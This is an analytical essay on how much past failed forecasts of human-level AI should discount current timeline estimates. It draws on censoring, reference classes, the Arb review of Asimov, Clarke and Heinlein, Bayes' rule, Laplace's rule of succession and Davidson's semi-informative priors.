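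Even a complete and accurate record would suffer from censoring. We can tell that a forecast was too early once its date passes, but we can't tell that one was too late until the event happens. Suppose that in 1980 a hundred people forecast human-level AI, with 25 each choosing 2000, 2020, 2060 and 2080, and that it arrives in 2040. Somebody who checks in 2026 will find fifty failed forecasts, all of which were too early, and may conclude that forecasters are too optimistic. After 2040 it will be clear that the other fifty were too late by the same amount on average, so the errors average out to zero.

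Michie's 1972 poll shows the effect in real data. When Grace looked at it in 2015, almost three quarters of the answers could not yet be shown wrong. The fifty-year answers have since failed, but it is too early to tell whether the 26 experts who expected a longer wait were roughly right or far too pessimistic.

Every forecast of human-level AI that has come due has failed, but we can learn nothing from this except that we don't have human-level AI. The same would be true of forecasts of any invention on the day before it first worked. Simon's date and Levy's projected date for a computer chess champion had both passed when Deep Blue won. Forecasts of smaller achievements are less affected by censoring, because many of those achievements have happened. Some of the dates in those forecasts were too early and others too late, and the largest errors were dates that were too late.

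The people who predicted human-level AI for 1980 or 1995 were still wrong, and some of them were very confident. The question is how much their mistakes should count against forecasts made fifty years later by other people using other methods.

### Whether old and new forecasts belong together

Some forecasters now have a trend to extend, which Simon and Minsky did not. According to Sarma and colleagues, the length of the research-like tasks that AI can finish on its own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The evaluation group METR estimated in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. If the doubling continued, models would complete tasks of a month's work around the end of 2028 and a year's work around the end of 2030. A forecaster who chose the wrong one of these lengths would then be off by only about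 two years.

But the tasks are mostly software, and employers expect success more than half the time. Somebody still has to judge how a machine that passes this test would do at everything else. Moravec projected the price of computing correctly but likewise couldn't tell from it when any particular ability would appear. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific dates for AGI as weak ones, which seems about right. Minsky's failed predictions shouldn't count fully against a forecast built on a measured trend, but the step from the trend to human-level AI is still mostly judgement, and the old failures are relevant to that step.

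Dates based on trends can also slip. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 by the end of 2025.

The choice of reference class, meaning the set of past cases we compare a new case with, is also easy to abuse. A sceptic can group today's forecasts with earlier forecasts of AI, none of which has succeeded, or group AI with alchemy, as Dreyfus did. An optimist can group AI with the things that serious scientific fields set out to build. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) lists eleven of these, which took a median of 75 years. Adding 75 years to the date of the Dartmouth workshop, 1956, gives 2031, though Davidson warns that a list of successes is a biased sample. An optimist could also choose the class of confident denials, such as the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic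 power in 1933, about a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

AI can be described in a way that fits each of these classes, so someone can support almost any answer by choosing the class to match. One check is whether AI shares the feature that made a class's members fail. Alchemists failed because chemical reactions can't change one element into another, and nobody has found a comparable barrier for AI. Giving weight to several classes also keeps any single choice from deciding the result.

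### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

A wider class would be long-range forecasts of technology in general. It is hard to find forecasters who weren't picked for being famously right or wrong. Holden Karnofsky thought of the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than their forecasts. He asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to check what the three writers had predicted in their non-fiction.

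The Arb team spent about eight weeks on 475 books, essays and interviews, roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction. They scored each prediction as right, wrong or unclear and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead. The percentages exclude unclear predictions, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

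| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. One of Heinlein's predictions about the common cold had to be right, because he predicted in one place that we would still be looking for a cure and in another that we would have conquered it.

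Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as we might expect of thoughtful people who weren't trying very hard. He thinks today's forecasts of AI deserve more trust, because the forecasters weigh arguments, survey experts and practise giving probabilities. He argues that even if these forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, that is good enough for us to take the possibility of transformative AI this century seriously.

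The study is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Most of the predictions had no date, so the Arb team used the average for the same writer. Only 18 scored predictions were difficult, clearly dated, and about what technology could do, and 11 of those were right. Readers disputed some of the scores, and the team changed at least one, for Heinlein's prediction about automatic control of all aircraft. The choice of writers may also be less neutral than Karnofsky hoped, since science fiction that predicted the future badly may be less likely to become classic. Critics of his comparison with current work suspect that some of the extra effort in that work goes into looking respectable.

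A more basic problem is that a hit rate of about 45% doesn't mean a new forecast has a 45% chance of being right, because a writer can raise the rate by predicting safer things. The study is evidence against the view that nobody can say anything useful about technology decades ahead, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular date for AI is any good.

Forecasters' confidence is a separate matter from their accuracy. Karnofsky also discusses *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Later judges found about 45% of the forecasts accurate, while Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as having been 90 to 95% sure of them. If he was right, a reader in the 1960s should have been about half as confident in the forecasts as Kahn and Wiener were.

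### When forecasters always say "soon"

In the worst case, forecasters would say human-level AI is near regardless of the facts. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence their forecasts would then provide.

Suppose a listener, before hearing any forecast, thinks human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years, and forecasters say "soon" 95% of the time whether or not it will. In 1,000 such situations, AI arrives within twenty years in 200, and forecasters say "soon" in 190 of those. They also say "soon" in 760 of the other 800. The listener therefore hears "soon" 950 times, and AI arrives within twenty years in 190 of those cases, which is the same 20% the listener started with.

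At worst, a habit of crying wolf makes the forecasters' word worthless, and the listener goes back to the 20% that the other evidence supports. The estimate should fall below 20% only if forecasters say "soon" less often when AI is near than when it isn't. If they said it 60% of the time when AI was near and 90% of the time when it wasn't, hearing it should lower the listener's estimate to 14%. Such a pattern is conceivable. Patrick Winston recalled that researchers had exaggerated most when money was short, and money may be short because progress is slow. But money is not short now, so this is a poor explanation of today's forecasts.

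Some listeners should still lower their estimates a lot. Someone who puts the chance at 50% only because experts keep saying so should drop to whatever they would have believed without the experts.

Assuming that forecasters always say "soon" is also too harsh, because researchers mostly stopped naming dates in the 1970s, and the median answer in a large 2016 survey was 45 years. To take invented numbers, if forecasters say "soon" 80% of the time when AI is near and 40% of the time when it isn't, a listener who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is near should raise that to 33% on hearing "soon." A change in what forecasters say can therefore be informative even if their dates are unreliable.

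### Seventy years without success

The failures are also evidence about the problem, not only about the forecasters. Many people have tried to build human-level AI since 1956 and haven't managed it, so it is probably hard.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this. Assume that each year has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before the first attempt every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> averaged over all values of *p*, which comes to 1/(*n* + 1). Dividing the chance of *n* + *m* failures by the chance of *n* gives the chance that the next *m* years will also bring no success:

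(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The years from 1956 to 2026 were 70 years without human-level AI. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another 20 years without it is 71/91, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of human-level AI by 2046. That chance reaches 50% after another 71 years.

Someone who knew only that AI had failed for seventy years, and who trusted Laplace's rule, would still put the chance of human-level AI within twenty years at more than one in five. This counts against the view that the failures alone make human-level AI a remote prospect.

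But the rule works badly for this purpose, as Davidson explains. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is implausibly high for an ambitious research project. Counting in months instead of years also raises the ten-year figure to 99%, though nothing about AI has changed. Davidson compares the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, when we know that most buildings last much longer.

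### Davidson's refinement

Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, kept the idea of repeated attempts but let the user choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in his standard version it falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. The chance of no success in the next *m* years is:

(*N* + *n* − 1) / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. With larger values, the seventy failures matter surprisingly little.

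| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within 20 years, seen from 1956 | Chance within 20 years after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 95% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Somebody who thought from the start that AI would take centuries expected seventy years of failure and learns little from it, so the low figures at the bottom of the table come almost entirely from the starting assumption. Davidson concludes that the failures so far can't by themselves justify a very low probability. To justify one, a sceptic has to argue that AI looked extremely hard before anybody tried.

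Davidson used four reference classes to choose the starting chance. He estimated 1 in 300 to 1 in 50 from technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Inventions that transformed work and society have been so rare that he set a ceiling of 1 in 130. He put another ceiling at about 1 in 100, because a higher chance would mean that implausibly many of the ambitious technologies now in progress should succeed each decade. Famous mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year, though he thought this class was the least relevant. He chose about 1 in 300 and called all four arguments fairly weak.

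He estimated the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. Counting attempts in years gave 4%. Counting them as percentage increases in total research effort gave 8%, and counting them as percentage increases in the computing power used for the largest system gave 15%. These two estimates were higher because research effort and computing power have both been growing fast. His overall estimate in 2021 was 8%, and choices he considered plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, which it hadn't, the overall estimate should fall to 4.6%.

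Davidson's 4% falls to 3% if he starts counting in 5000 BC instead of 1956. Sceptics might prefer the earlier date because people have been trying to automate work since antiquity. He weighted each year by how fast technology was advancing, so the centuries before 1956 count as only about 139 extra years. He also tried assuming an initial 20% chance that AGI is impossible. With the 1-in-300 assumption, the failures up to 2020 raise that chance only to 23%.

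There are stronger objections to the method. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's work, argued that AGI has no clear "first trial", so its probability means nothing and the whole approach is "useless". Davidson's answer is that the trials are a convenience. The spread of probability over how long AGI might take is what matters, and we can judge whether it looks reasonable without believing in the trials. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the result depends heavily on what looks reasonable to the person choosing the numbers. One academic reviewer objected to using a single probability at all, because it doesn't distinguish a coin we know to be fair from one we know nothing about.

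The most important limit of Davidson's estimate is deliberate. The estimate is for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how many researchers and how much computing AI had, and that it hadn't yet succeeded. That person has never heard of language models. Davidson says people should use measurements instead where they can measure both how far they have come and how fast they are progressing, as with the number of transistors on a chip.

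### The size of the discount

If a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, how much we should lower that probability depends on which view of the record we accept.

| View of the record | What the 50% becomes |
|---|---|
| The forecast rests on better methods than the old ones (close to Karnofsky's view) | Little change |
| Forecasters are as overconfident as Kahn and Wiener | About 25% |
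| Forecasters' word is worthless, and Laplace's rule is the best guide left | 22% |
| Forecasters' word is worthless, and Davidson's 1-in-300 assumption is the best guide left | 5% |

The table has no row for Mitchell's argument because it supports a wider range rather than a particular number. The table also omits the sceptic's figure of under 0.1% within seven years, because it can't be derived from the record. Even the 1-in-300 assumption gives about 2% over seven years.

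The last two figures already account for the seventy years of failure, so it would be a mistake to lower them again because earlier forecasts failed. They don't account for anything AI can now do. Getting from 5% back to 50% would take evidence 19 times as likely if human-level AI is less than twenty years away as if it isn't. Starting from 22%, evidence about three and a half times as likely would be enough. People who have watched the same models improve disagree about whether they have seen evidence that strong, and the forecasts of 1960 can't resolve that disagreement.
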